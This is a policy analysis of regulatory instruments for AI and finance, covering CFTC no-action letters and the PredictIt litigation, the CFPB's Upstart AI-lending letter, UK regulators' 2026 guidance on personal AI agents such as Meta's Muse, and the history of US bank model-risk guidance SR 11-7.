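The relief covers little beyond broker registration. Katten points out that it doesn't extend to the rules against fraud or the requirements for running an exchange. Other federal agencies can apply their own laws, and prosecutors can still bring criminal charges.

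The Commodity Exchange Act, the main US derivatives law, also gives customers a limited right to sue for losses that certain violations cause. Staff can't waive that right, because their promise concerns only what they themselves will recommend. A judge may find the staff's reasoning persuasive but doesn't have to follow it.

States also keep their power under the same Act to sue in federal court over many violations, and they can also try to enforce their own fraud and gambling laws. Massachusetts sued the prediction market Kalshi in 2025 over sports contracts that the state regards as unlicensed gambling, even though Kalshi is an exchange registered with the CFTC. A wallet maker that relied on a staff letter to offer similar contracts would have a weaker defence than a registered exchange like Kalshi.

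The SEC statement has no more authority. According to a footnote, it has "no legal force or effect" and the commissioners have neither approved nor disapproved it.

People who object to a no-action letter have few ways to challenge it. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce. A consumer group that thought the Phantom letter too generous would probably struggle to get a court to review it. Recipients whose letters were withdrawn have had more success in court.

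### PredictIt and the withdrawal of a letter

PredictIt is a market where people trade contracts on political events, such as who will win an election. In October 2014, CFTC staff gave a no-action letter to Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand, which wanted to run the market for research. The letter let the market operate without registering as an exchange, provided it served academic purposes and made no profit. Each contract could have at most 5,000 traders, and no one could invest more than $850 in a contract. Aristotle, a US political data company, ran the market for the university.

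In August 2022 the staff withdrew the letter, saying that the university had not kept to the letter's terms but not explaining how. They told the university to close the remaining contracts by 15 February 2023. Some of those contracts concerned the 2024 presidential election, so traders would have had to close out their positions long before the result. A group of traders, academics and companies behind the market sued in Texas, with the trader Kevin Clarke as lead plaintiff. The university did not join the suit.

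In January 2023, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, stopped the shutdown while it considered the case. In March the CFTC staff replaced their withdrawal with a preliminary one, which listed alleged violations and invited a response. They argued that this left the court with nothing to decide.

The court disagreed in *Clarke v. CFTC* (July 2023), holding that the withdrawal was a final agency action that courts could review, and that it was probably unlawful because the staff had not properly explained it. The letter allowed the staff to end the relief at their discretion, but the court did not accept that this freed them from giving reasons. It ordered the lower court to issue a preliminary injunction protecting the market while the case went on.

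Under the ruling, staff can still withdraw a no-action letter if they explain why and consider the people who relied on it. The court did not hold that a letter protects its recipient from private claims or from action by the states. Courts outside those three states don't have to follow the decision, but a company can often choose where to sue, as PredictIt's supporters did.

*Clarke* weakens one argument for informal instruments, that officials can quickly reverse a mistake. If the CFTC staff decided next year that the September position had gone too far, any provider that had built a product around it could ask a court in Texas to review the withdrawal. Staff could defend the withdrawal more easily if they had collected evidence of harm, which is another reason to require reports from the start. They could also set a firm end date in the letter, since a company that knew when its relief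 would expire would have a weaker claim that it had relied on the relief continuing.

PredictIt survived the dispute, and in July 2025 CFTC staff issued new terms that removed the limit of 5,000 traders and raised the investment cap from $850 to $3,500. Staff had set the $850 cap for a small academic project, but it had applied to a national political betting market for more than ten years. In September 2025 the agency approved a fully regulated exchange for the business.

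## The Upstart letter: no-action relief for an AI lender

In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending in the US, gave its first no-action letter to Upstart, an online lender whose main product was a machine-learning model. Unlike the CFTC staff's later letter to Phantom, it required the company to report how its users fared. Upstart sent the bureau data for almost five years, then gave up the letter because it wanted to change the model faster than the bureau could review the changes.

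### What the letter covered

Upstart used a model to decide whether an applicant should get a personal loan and at what interest rate. At first, one bank made the loans and outside investors could then buy into them. Besides income and credit history, the model could use an applicant's job, degree and school. Upstart argued that credit scores penalise young people and recent immigrants, who have had little time to build a credit history.

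The letter concerned the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. As the bureau applied the law at the time, a lender could break it unintentionally. For example, a model that favours graduates of colleges with few Black students may refuse Black applicants more often, even if race isn't one of its inputs. Lawyers call this disparate impact. It was unlawful if the lender had no good business reason for the practice, or could meet the same need in a less discriminatory way.

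Upstart said in its *Request for a No-Action Letter* (2017) that it could not tell how much testing would satisfy the law, and that this uncertainty had made it hard to raise capital and discouraged it from expanding. Its platform had been running since 2014 and had already arranged more than 80,000 loans worth over $1 billion. The no-action letter therefore came too late to influence the platform's original design, but before most of the company's growth.

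D’Angelo (2017), the bureau's head of supervision and enforcement, wrote that staff had "no present intention" to recommend action under the Act over the model as Upstart had described it. The letter ran for three years, but staff could revoke it at any time, for instance if Upstart changed a material feature of the product.

A second letter, issued in November 2020 for another three years, gave Upstart broader protection. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2020), the bureau itself, not only its staff, committed not to bring a case, and the commitment also covered the bureau's power to punish unfair, deceptive or abusive practices.

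### What Upstart had to report

Under the 2017 letter, Upstart tested its model for discrimination and for its effect on access to credit, and reported to the bureau every quarter. It had to notify the bureau before making new variables available to the live model. It also promised not to claim that the bureau had endorsed the product.

The 2020 letter added to these duties. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, Upstart had to submit regular technical reports on each part of the model, test its accuracy for different groups, and research less discriminatory versions. Upstart also had to give the bureau the code it used to carry out the testing plan. These reporting terms are much stronger than those in the Phantom letter. But the testing plan was confidential, so outsiders could not check whether its tests were good.

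### How the model compared with a traditional one

Upstart measured the model's effect by running its applicants through a hypothetical "traditional" model and comparing the two models' decisions and prices. The traditional model used ordinary application and credit-file data and no machine learning.

The CFPB published highlights of the results in August 2019, in *An update on credit access and the Bureau’s first No-Action Letter*. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than the traditional one, and the average annual percentage rate (APR) on approved loans was 16% lower. Approvals rose by between 23% and 29% in every race, ethnicity and sex group tested. Under Upstart's model, applicants under 25 were 32% more likely to get a loan, and applicants with incomes below $50,000 were 13% more likely.

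In its renewal application, Upstart (2020) gave the price changes in percentage points and added figures for a second year. Near-prime applicants are those with middling credit scores, from 620 to 660.

| Upstart's model against the traditional model | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra approvals, all applicants | 27% | 44% |
| Reduction in APR, all applicants | 3.57 points | 4.79 points |
| Extra approvals, near-prime applicants | 95% | 105% |
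| Reduction in APR, near-prime applicants | 5.42 points | 6.93 points |

The 2018 figures imply that the average APR fell from about 22% to just under 19%. On a three-year loan of $12,000, about Upstart's average loan size in 2017, the drop would save the borrower roughly $22 a month.

### What the comparison could not show

Upstart built both models, ran the simulations and supplied these results, and the bureau did not replicate them. The company nonetheless introduced them in a blog post on its website with the words "According to the CFPB". This did not quite break its promise about endorsement, but it gave the company's figures a regulator's authority.

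The traditional model was also a poor proxy for the loans available elsewhere, since real lenders differ and change their methods. The results also depend on which people are compared. In an earlier test, in 2016, Upstart's model beat a simpler one by 6.8 points of APR among people who had taken Upstart loans, but by 5.6 points among all applicants. Neither figure measures how the model would perform on an ordinary bank's customers.

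A lender can approve more people by accepting more defaults, and the results the bureau published include no default rates. In its 2020 application, Upstart imitated three large banks' lending models and reported that its own model approved significantly more people at the same loss rate, but this comparison was also the company's own simulation.

The main gap in the argument about schools is that the figures combine the effects of the extra data and of machine learning. Upstart might have achieved most of the improvement with machine learning alone, without asking where anyone studied. A third model, with machine learning but no education data, could have settled this, but the published results don't include one.

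The fair lending test was also limited, because it only checked whether Upstart's model produced larger disparities than the traditional one. It found none that called for further analysis under the plan, but a traditional model can have large disparities of its own. Suppose it approves 40 of every 100 white applicants and 28 of every 100 Black applicants. If a new model approves 25% more of each group, it approves 50 and 35, and the gap grows from 12 to 15 percentage points.

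### The dispute over schools

Around the time Upstart listed on the stock market in December 2020, several non-profit groups objected to its use of education data, including which university an applicant had attended. Senators wrote to the company's chief executive, citing a report that such data could harm borrowers of colour. Upstart agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

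CFPB's *Policy Statement on No-Action Letters* (2025) reports that the monitor found "statistically and practically significant" disparities in approvals for Black applicants. This does not establish that Upstart broke the law, since a lender may be able to justify a disparity. The monitor and Upstart could not agree on how to assess this, and the monitor ended the arrangement. The policy statement is a partisan source, because the bureau's leaders wrote it to explain why they had scrapped the old letters and what they would now require. It doesn't include Upstart's side.

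Upstart justified using education data by saying it helps predict who will repay, especially among people with short credit histories. The company also argued in 2017 that its model weighs all variables together, so judging the effect of any one alone would be misleading. That is a fair point about the model, but critics could still compare its results with and without the school data. When the letter ended, Upstart's head of public policy, Nat Hoopes, said it had designed its fair lending programme to "meet or exceed" the bureau's standards, Banking Dive reported.

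But the bureau had not set a clear standard. In its 2020 application, Upstart complained that regulators expected lenders to run statistical tests without saying what result would count as an unjustified disparity. By then the bureau had three years of Upstart's reports, which it could have used to propose an industry-wide threshold. Without one, the monitor and the company had no agreed way to settle their argument.

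### Why the letter ended

As the letter required, Upstart told the bureau on 13 April 2022 that it planned to add a significant number of new variables to the model. The bureau asked for more time to review them. Upstart then applied to shorten the letter's term to the end of May, and the bureau treated this as a request to end the letter. It issued the termination order on 8 June, eight weeks after Upstart's notice (CFPB (2022)).

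Consumer Finance Monitor (2022) quotes the bureau's reasons. The bureau had "not performed the analysis necessary" to say whether the model broke the law. It feared that the public would take the letter as an endorsement, so it would have to monitor the model more rigorously to keep the letter in force responsibly. It agreed with Upstart that such a review would prevent "quick business decisions".

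Upstart said it needed to keep its risk models accurate while the economy was changing quickly, according to American Banker's *CFPB ends no-action letter with fintech lender Upstart Network*. This is plausible, because a model trained when interest rates were low could misjudge borrowers as rates rise, and updating it months late could lead to bad loans. Upstart also noted that the bureau had shut its innovation programme the month before, which suggests the letter had become less valuable to the company.

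Both sides acted reasonably under the letter's terms, but those terms tied the relief to a particular description of the model. Upstart said in its 2017 request that it had no current plans to add variables, yet by 2020 the model used more than 800 of them.

The letter may also have helped Upstart grow. Its bank partners made 1.3 million loans in 2021, worth $11.8 billion. In its 2025 policy statement, the bureau noted that other companies had similar models but that Upstart became a market leader after getting the letter. This doesn't prove that the letter caused the growth, but Upstart had told the bureau in 2017 that legal uncertainty was holding it back, so the relief clearly had some value to the company. By the time the letter ended, Upstart no longer needed it to get established.

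### Relief for software that keeps changing

Upstart released nine major versions of its model between 2014 and late 2020, or about one every eight months. At that rate, a three-year letter would have to cover four or five versions.

An AI agent could change much more often. Its maker can replace the underlying model, rewrite the agent's instructions or connect it to a new tool, and any of these changes may affect what it buys. Upstart built its own model, so it could warn the bureau of changes. Robinhood's customers connect agents that run on other companies' models, and those companies can update the models without telling Robinhood. If Robinhood held a letter describing these agents in detail, it might not know when the description had become wrong.

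A regulator could instead base the letter on what the agent is allowed to do. Suppose a company wants relief for an agent that pays household bills. The letter could allow payments of up to $300 to billers the customer has approved, and require a monthly count of mistaken payments. The company could install a new model at any time if it passed a fixed set of tests and the error rate stayed below an agreed limit. The company would need new permission only to expand the agent's powers, such as by letting it borrow money.

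This approach suits mistakes that customers can see, such as paying a bill twice. It is harder to apply to discrimination, which shows up only across thousands of decisions. A lender would have to test every new version for bias before release, and the regulator would have to decide beforehand which results count as a failure. The bureau never set such a standard for Upstart. Companies could tune their agents to pass a fixed set of tests, so the regulator would need to change the tests periodically.

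### From adoption to revival

The bureau issued the Upstart letter under a 2016 policy designed to produce only a few letters a year. After a change of leadership, the bureau created an Office of Innovation and made relief easier to get, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulatory Sandboxes at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*. In September 2019 it adopted a broader no-action policy and a Compliance Assistance Sandbox. Despite its name, the sandbox was closer to legal protection than to a supervised trial. A company with an approval could rely on safe harbours in certain consumer finance laws, which protected it from liability as long as it followed the approved terms.

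The best-known sandbox approval, which did not involve AI, went to Payactiv in December 2020. Payactiv advances workers part of their pay before payday, and the bureau gave no such approval to its competitors. In June 2022 the bureau told Payactiv that it was considering ending the approval because it had evidence that the company's marketing used the approval to suggest an endorsement. Payactiv then asked the bureau to end the approval, and the bureau agreed that month.

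New leaders let both policies expire on 30 September 2022. They said the policies had failed to promote innovation that benefited consumers and had fallen short on transparency and public participation, according to the bankers' association ICBA (2022).

The bureau revived both policies in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, with conditions that responded to Upstart and Payactiv. It would not give a letter to one firm alone, and would invite competitors to apply for the same relief. It would publish each application for 60 days of comment. Letters would last two years, and recipients could not advertise them. Companies that had faced federal consumer finance enforcement in the past five years could not apply.

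These conditions would have reduced the risk of capture and of misleading claims. They would also have made the letters slower to get and less attractive, because a company would have to show its plans to rivals and then share the benefit with them.

The revived policy was worse for software that changes. A letter would lapse automatically if a company materially changed its product so that it no longer matched the description, unless the bureau approved the modification first. The bureau expected to decide within 30 days of receiving a complete application, which is quick for a regulator but slow for a company that updates its agent every two weeks. The policy statement describes the rule as a defence against "bait-and-switch" tactics, which is unfair to Upstart because it gave notice of its changes before making them.

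### The 2025 withdrawal and what remains

On 12 May 2025, four months after publishing the revived policies, the bureau withdrew them along with 65 other guidance documents. The 60-day comment period alone would have taken about half that time, so few companies could have completed an application.

Russell Vought, the acting director, gave three reasons for withdrawing the guidance in CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The bureau would issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It needed less guidance because it was cutting back enforcement. It also held that companies' or others' reliance on the documents did not justify keeping them, since guidance is generally not binding. The burden argument does not fit the no-action and sandbox policies well, because both existed to give companies relief.

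Two of the 67 documents were explicitly about algorithms. A 2022 circular explained that lenders that use complex algorithms to make credit decisions must still tell rejected applicants the specific reasons. A 2024 circular covered employers' use of algorithmic scores and background reports in hiring and promotion. A 2023 circular on the sample forms lenders use to explain refusals also mattered to AI lenders.

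Others could have been relevant to AI agents, although the bureau did not write them with agents in mind. One dealt with websites and other digital intermediaries that steer people towards particular financial products, as an agent choosing a credit card might. Another covered unlawful terms in consumer contracts, which could have mattered for clauses that make customers pay for an agent's mistakes.

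The withdrawal did not repeal any statute or regulation, so lenders still have to explain why they refuse credit. But the bureau no longer publishes its view of how this requirement applies to complex models. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2025) treats the withdrawal as a rule, which suggests that agencies can have procedural duties when they withdraw guidance.

The bureau called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but there is no clear sign that it has reissued either the no-action policy or the sandbox policy. It withdrew more guidance in June 2026, this time 2020 advice on special credit programmes for underserved communities, which it called outdated after rolling back its fair lending rules, according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*. By October, lenders were finding it easier to get good marks from the bureau's examiners, according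 to PYMNTS's *CFPB Adopts ‘Lighter Touch’ Bank Supervision Amid Funding Battle* (2026).

A promise not to enforce has little value to a company that does not expect enforcement. An AI lender today has more reason to worry about state attorneys general and its own borrowers, who can sue under the lending laws whatever the bureau promises.

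## UK regulators' guidance on personal AI agents

UK regulators were adding to their guidance while the CFPB was cutting back its own. In autumn 2026, four of them explained how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act for consumers rather than for businesses. They did not make new binding rules or waive existing ones. The last of the four regulators' documents came out on 24 November, the day Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the UK.

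### The joint statement and the CMA's guidance

The four regulators cooperate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). They are the FCA; the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which also enforces consumer law; the data protection regulator (ICO); and the communications regulator, Ofcom. On 30 October they published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), on their work on personal agents and the laws that already apply. Loosemore's *Latest Agentic Score* (2026) summarises it as a reminder that the law still covers agents, especially those offered to consumers.

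To learn what this means in practice, a company has to read each regulator's own documents. The CMA published one of the most specific, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, on 9 March 2026, more than eight months before Muse arrived. Under this guidance, a business is responsible for its agent's actions in the same way as for an employee's, even if another company built the agent. For example, if a shop's agent wrongly refuses a refund, the shop can't pass the blame to its software supplier.

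The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asks firms that deploy agents to test them before release, have a person regularly check the agents' decisions and fix problems quickly. Firms should also tell customers that they are dealing with AI if knowing this might affect the customers' decisions. These duties affect developers mainly through their contracts with these firms, because the CMA expects a business to check what its supplier has done.

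Most of the guidance concerns agents that businesses use to deal with customers, for instance to answer queries or run marketing campaigns, whereas a personal agent works for the customer. On the day Muse launched, the CMA (2026) applied the same law to companies that supply personal agents. These suppliers must explain an agent's risks and limits at sign-up and during use. They must let users easily control what the agent can access and how much it can do alone. Their terms must match their marketing, without "surprises for the consumer about where responsibility lies".

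Robinhood's terms, which leave customers with the losses from an agent's trades, would be scrutinised more strictly in the UK. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, an unfair term does not bind a consumer. The CMA has not said that every such clause is unfair, so a court might still uphold a clear and reasonably balanced one.

The CMA gives shops little specific guidance on orders placed by a customer's agent. Existing law partly addresses unwanted orders by letting UK consumers cancel most online purchases within 14 days. But this right doesn't cover food that spoils quickly, so a customer whose agent bought too much fresh milk might have to keep it.

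### The letter to ministers

On 16 November, the four regulators wrote to the Chancellor, two other cabinet ministers and the minister for AI. According to the DRCF (2026), they reported on their joint work and stated what they expect of firms that bring personal agents to market. They want these firms, both developers and deployers, to approach regulators "early and openly". Some had done so, but the regulators complained that engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators" (quoted in Loosemore).

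The letter also puts the complaint to ministers, who could propose legislation to make early contact compulsory. Regulators can't pass such legislation themselves. Loosemore, a former government digital official, thinks ministers have been too passive. He points out that no senior figure in government has published a position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf. An agent's mistake in a benefits claim, for example, could have much worse consequences than an unwanted purchase.

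### What the FCA expects

The FCA set out its expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November. The regulator warned that agents could "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity", according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

Developers and social media platforms have to work out which of their agents' activities need authorisation, the UK term for a financial licence. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the FCA also wants AI providers to give clear disclaimers about the limits of financial information and advice, and to back them with safeguards in the product. The safeguards matter more, because a disclaimer won't stop an agent from moving money.

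Banks and other authorised firms that deploy agents remain responsible for them, even if someone else built them. Firms must understand how much autonomy an agent has and be able to control its risks as they arise. The FCA's Consumer Duty already requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and help customers pursue their financial objectives. For an agent, this includes making sure customers understand how much authority they are handing over, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). In separate advice to consumers, the FCA says they can grant that authority by approving every transaction or by letting the agent act within set limits.

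The FCA asks firms that receive orders from AI agents how they will know that they are dealing with an agent, what the agent is allowed to do and what the customer has agreed to. Firms also have to decide whether to accept payments from agents, and who would be liable if they did. For example, if an agent tells a bank to send £900 to a new payee, the bank can check that the login is valid, but the login doesn't show whether the customer set a limit of £100.

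The Mills Review, which the FCA published in July 2026, supports giving each agent a verifiable identity, separate from the customer's. It also says consumers should be able to give an agent limited authority and later take it back. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the review recognises that the UK does not yet define agent identity, and that companies are writing their own standards, which may not work together. The FCA is therefore asking banks to check facts that they have no common way of checking. Banks can't solve this problem alone, so a shared standard would help more than asking each bank to devise its own answer.

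The FCA plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint", where technology companies, financial firms and policymakers would work on such questions together. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reports that firms can register their interest but that the sprint has no date yet. Meanwhile, developers can use the FCA's testing services.

### When an agent needs a licence

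The regulatory perimeter is the line between activities that need a licence and those that do not. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, carrying on a regulated activity in the UK without authorisation or an exemption is a crime. Parliament decides which activities count, so the FCA can't change the perimeter to accommodate a promising product. Whether a company needs a licence depends on what it does, such as arranging loans, and not on whether it calls itself a technology provider.

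According to Stan, a company crosses into regulated activity when its agent moves from giving information to acting, for instance by moving money, arranging borrowing or making investment decisions. This is a useful rule of thumb, but relying on it alone would be risky because the FCA's list of activities that may need authorisation, as Albu reports it, also includes financial advice, financial promotions and some information services. An agent can do all three without carrying out a transaction.

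Suppose someone asks an assistant about borrowing £5,000 for a new boiler. The assistant explains how interest works and lists the rates ten lenders publish. Its maker probably doesn't need authorisation for this. But consumer law already applies, and the CMA expects a comparison service to disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers.

The maker then adds links to lenders, who pay it for each new borrower. UK law treats introducing a would-be borrower to a lender as credit broking, so the maker may now need authorisation, even though the customer still fills in the form. If the assistant also reads her bank accounts to see what she can afford, that could count as a separate regulated service.

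In the next version, the assistant chooses a loan, completes the application and submits it. Because it is now clearly acting, its maker should expect to need authorisation for credit broking. This version could also harm the customer in a new way, because a full credit application usually leaves a record on the applicant's credit file. If the assistant applies to six lenders to find the best rate, the customer's next loan could be more expensive.

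Business Quarter notes that companies may have to repeat the assessment as they add features. A company can do this for a loan feature because it decides when to build one. But a general-purpose agent that can fill in any web form might apply for a loan simply because a user asked it to. It is unclear whether the agent's maker would then be arranging the loan or the customer would be applying with a tool. The Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's assistant as the user's tool, but it was interpreting an American hacking law, and a UK court would not have to follow it.

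The FCA acknowledges that personalisation also makes it harder to tell information from a recommendation. A list of ten loans is information, but if an agent knows the user's salary and debts and shows her only one loan, that starts to look like a recommendation.

A cautious maker could apply for authorisation, pass users to an authorised broker or block its agent from submitting loan forms. Lenders have a reason to insist on one of these steps, because a lender that knowingly takes business from an unauthorised broker may need the FCA's permission to enforce the loan. Customers also benefit, because they can generally take complaints about an authorised firm, but usually not an unauthorised one, to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation.

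### The legal weight of the guidance

The CMA's guidance on agents is not legally binding, as the law firm RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). The DRCF's statement and letter don't bind companies either, because the DRCF is a voluntary forum with no enforcement powers of its own. A company can ignore all these documents without breaking the law, as long as it complies with the laws they describe.

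Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide that a company has broken consumer law without going to court first, and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. For Meta, which had revenue of roughly $200 billion in 2025, the maximum would be about $20 billion. The CMA's fines so far are much smaller. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports that the CMA had opened 20 investigations by mid-October, and that since April 2026 it had imposed just over £11.8 million in fines and ordered £2.3 million in redress.

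The FCA's guidance gives firms some protection, because the FCA's policy is not to take action over conduct that it considers in line with the guidance in force at the time. Vague guidance gives less protection. For example, an instruction to "consider" whether to accept agents' payments doesn't tell a bank what it must do to be safe from FCA action. The policy also doesn't bind courts or limit customers' rights.

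Firms can still end up owing customers large sums under broad principles. Customers can't sue for damages under the Consumer Duty, but the ombudsman takes the FCA's rules and guidance into account when deciding what is fair. In 2011, British banks went to court over how the FCA's predecessor wanted them to handle complaints about payment protection insurance, which they had sold alongside loans. They argued that the regulator was using its general principles to impose duties beyond its detailed rules. They lost, and the industry eventually paid its customers about £38 billion. A company that deploys agents today could similarly find out years later how much a vague duty will cost it.

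UK regulators can also revise guidance quickly. In October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a set of examples of good and poor practice, and had updated the page by 1 December. A company that relied on an older version could go to court, but it would usually need to show that the regulator had given it a clear and unqualified promise. The autumn documents contain little that would meet that test. The regulators can therefore correct a mistake more easily than the CFTC staff could withdraw PredictIt's letter, but companies get less certainty.

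The FCA does not plan extra regulations for AI and will rely on its existing framework. Guidance is likely to be its main instrument for some time, although the Mills Review recommended considering whether the regulatory perimeter is still in the right place, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

### Whether companies cooperate voluntarily

The UK launch of Meta's Muse is the best evidence that talking to companies works. Meta told the CMA about its plans several weeks before the launch and, after discussions, changed Muse's terms to make them fairer to consumers. The CMA is still in talks with Meta and plans to review how Muse works in practice. Meta also gave the data regulator a voluntary commitment on monitoring, according to Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026). The word "required" in that title is too strong, since the CMA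 describes discussions rather than an order.

The CMA has not said which terms changed. Accepting responsibility for mistaken purchases would be a major concession by Meta, much more significant than rewording a cancellation clause. Publishing the changes would let outsiders judge how much the talks achieved and show Meta's rivals what the CMA expects of them. The CMA could also fine Meta billions, so Meta's cooperation is weak evidence of how companies would treat a regulator without such powers.

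The regulators' complaint to ministers is evidence on the other side. The sentence Loosemore quotes doesn't name the firms that held back, and none appears to have replied in public. Companies have reasons to delay, since briefing four regulators reveals plans for an unreleased product and invites requests for changes. UK law also sets no general deadline for telling regulators about a new agent. A short compulsory notice period, perhaps 60 days, would remove the advantage of staying quiet, but it would also slow small companies with harmless products.

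Companies that comment publicly tend to be the ones that took part. In the DRCF's own summary of its workshops on agents, the UK and Ireland head of government affairs at Salesforce, which mainly sells software to businesses, praised the regulators' "proactive and collaborative approach". Other participants, especially small firms and sole traders, wanted clearer guidance on data protection.

In November 2025 the banks' trade body, UK Finance (2025), argued that regulators should not issue guidance on agents prematurely and should aim it at "specific points of genuine uncertainty". Its members have an interest in light regulation, but this is a sensible standard. By that standard, the FCA was right to ask about payments that agents order, but it left the banks to answer the question.

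### Which products came first

Muse had more than 11 million users in the US and Canada by 9 November (Ingham, 2026, *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks*), so Meta had settled much of the design before bringing the product to Britain. Contract terms are easier than design to change for a single country, and the CMA's talks came early enough to improve them before the first UK customers signed up. The FCA published its expectations on launch day, too late to shape the version those customers received, though it had already been talking to companies planning such products.

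Clifton (2026), in *Meta’s AI agent Muse launches in the UK*, calls Muse the first AI agent that a Big Tech company has launched in the country. Smaller companies had launched agents there earlier, such as Perplexity, which made its Comet browser free worldwide in October 2025. British banks were also testing agents for customer-facing tasks by that December, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). NatWest was testing the technology on complaints.

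The guidance came after these products had launched but before they reached the mass market. In research for the FCA, about a fifth of UK adults, or roughly 11 million people, seemed likely to use AI that acts on its own within goals they set. The UK regulators also acted faster than US regulators had with Robinhood.

The regulators know less about what happens after a launch. They have opened an online form where people can describe problems with Muse and other agents. The form may reveal a serious fault quickly, but it can't show how common mistakes are, because most users won't fill it in and some won't notice that their agent overpaid. Meta could probably count cancelled orders, disputed payments and purchases that exceeded a user's limit. The regulators could ask Meta for those figures each month, and ask the same of companies that launch the similar products the CMA expects in the coming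 months.

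## US bank model-risk guidance and the legal force of guidance

The UK guidance on agents is too new to show how long such documents last, but US guidance on banks' use of models has a much longer record. Banks organised their work around it for fifteen years, although it was never binding. In April 2026 federal regulators replaced it with guidance that does not cover AI agents.

### What regulators asked of banks in 2011

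Before the 2008 financial crisis, many banks relied on risk models that badly underestimated how losses would rise together. One response was the 2011 *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* from the Federal Reserve (the Fed), which is the US central bank and also supervises banks, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers call the guidance SR 11-7, after its Fed number. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, adopted it in 2017.

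The agencies defined a model as a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. Suppose a bank's model uses a credit card applicant's income and payment history to estimate a 4% chance of default. The estimate could be wrong because the model contains an error or because staff misuse a sound model, for instance by applying one built on data from salaried workers to people with irregular earnings.

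The main safeguard was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who are independent enough to find a model's flaws and influential enough to get them fixed. At the card lender, this could come from a team whose pay does not depend on card sales and that has the power to stop the bank from using the model. The agencies warned against leaving this analysis to the model's users, who are less likely to question a result that benefits them.

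Banks were also expected to document each model's theory and data, test it with extreme inputs, validate it and compare its estimates with what later happened. They were to review every model, including those they had bought, at least once a year.

### How examiners gave the text practical force

The agencies wrote that "all banks should ensure" their policies were consistent with the guidance, but set no penalty for banks that didn't comply. The pressure to comply came from examiners, who work full-time at the largest banks. If they find that a bank doesn't check its models, they can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal criticism that management has to address. Ignoring it can lower the bank's confidential rating, hold up a merger or lead to enforcement. The legal basis is the agencies' power over unsafe or unsound practices, but examiners could use the guidance as their description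 of safe practice.

Banks spent heavily as a result, particularly on periodic validation and documentation, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Orrick adds that industry feedback and OCC comments suggested the guidance was applied more strictly than the agencies had intended, especially at small banks. In 2025 the OCC had to clarify that community banks did not need to validate their models every year. This is good evidence that the guidance changed what banks did, but not that the changes prevented losses.

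In 2021 the agencies adopted a binding rule that examiners would not criticise a bank for failing to comply with guidance. Examiners could still cite guidance as an example of safe conduct. An examiner could no longer write that a bank had violated SR 11-7, but could write that its model checks were unsafe and that SR 11-7 described better ones, so the rule may have made little practical difference to many banks.

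*If It Walks Like a Duck*, by the law firm Hunton, argues that bank regulators issued regulations "masquerading" as guidance and so avoided public comment, cost-benefit analysis and review by Congress.

### What GAO decided about SR 11-7

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires agencies to send each new rule to Congress and to GAO, its audit office, before the rule takes effect. Congress can then overturn the rule by joint resolution. Senators can't filibuster the resolution, but the president can veto it. If it becomes law, the agency can't reissue the rule in substantially the same form unless a new law authorizes it.

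The Fed had never sent SR 11-7 to Congress. In April 2019, the month the Senate Banking Committee held a hearing on supervisory guidance, Senator Thom Tillis asked GAO whether the Fed should have done so. GAO concluded that October that it should have, in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Supervision and Regulation Letter 11-7* (2019).

The Congressional Review Act borrows its definition of a rule from the Administrative Procedure Act. GAO found that SR 11-7 met this definition because the Fed had issued it, it concerned future conduct, and it set out what supervisors expected. GAO also found that none of the Act's three exceptions applied. The guidance applied to every bank the Fed supervised, so it was not a rule for particular parties. It did not concern the Fed's own management or staff. It could lead banks to change how they operated, so it was not an internal procedure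 with no substantial effect on outsiders.

The Fed argued that its supervisory letters are not binding. GAO accepted this but considered it irrelevant, because Congress meant the Act to cover non-binding documents too. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* therefore overstates the decision when it describes GAO as finding that SR 11-7 carried "full supervisory expectation regardless of its label".

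GAO's decision meant Congress could overturn SR 11-7, but it did not, and the guidance stayed in use for another six and a half years. When GAO classifies an unsubmitted document as a rule, Congress treats the publication of GAO's opinion in the Congressional Record as if the agency had submitted the document (Brannon and Carey, *The Congressional Review Act*, 2024). Congress first overturned a document this way in 2018, when it rejected a CFPB bulletin on discrimination in car loans. Banks could not easily use GAO's decision in court, because the Act bars judicial review, and most courts have taken this to cover claims that an agency failed to submit a rule.

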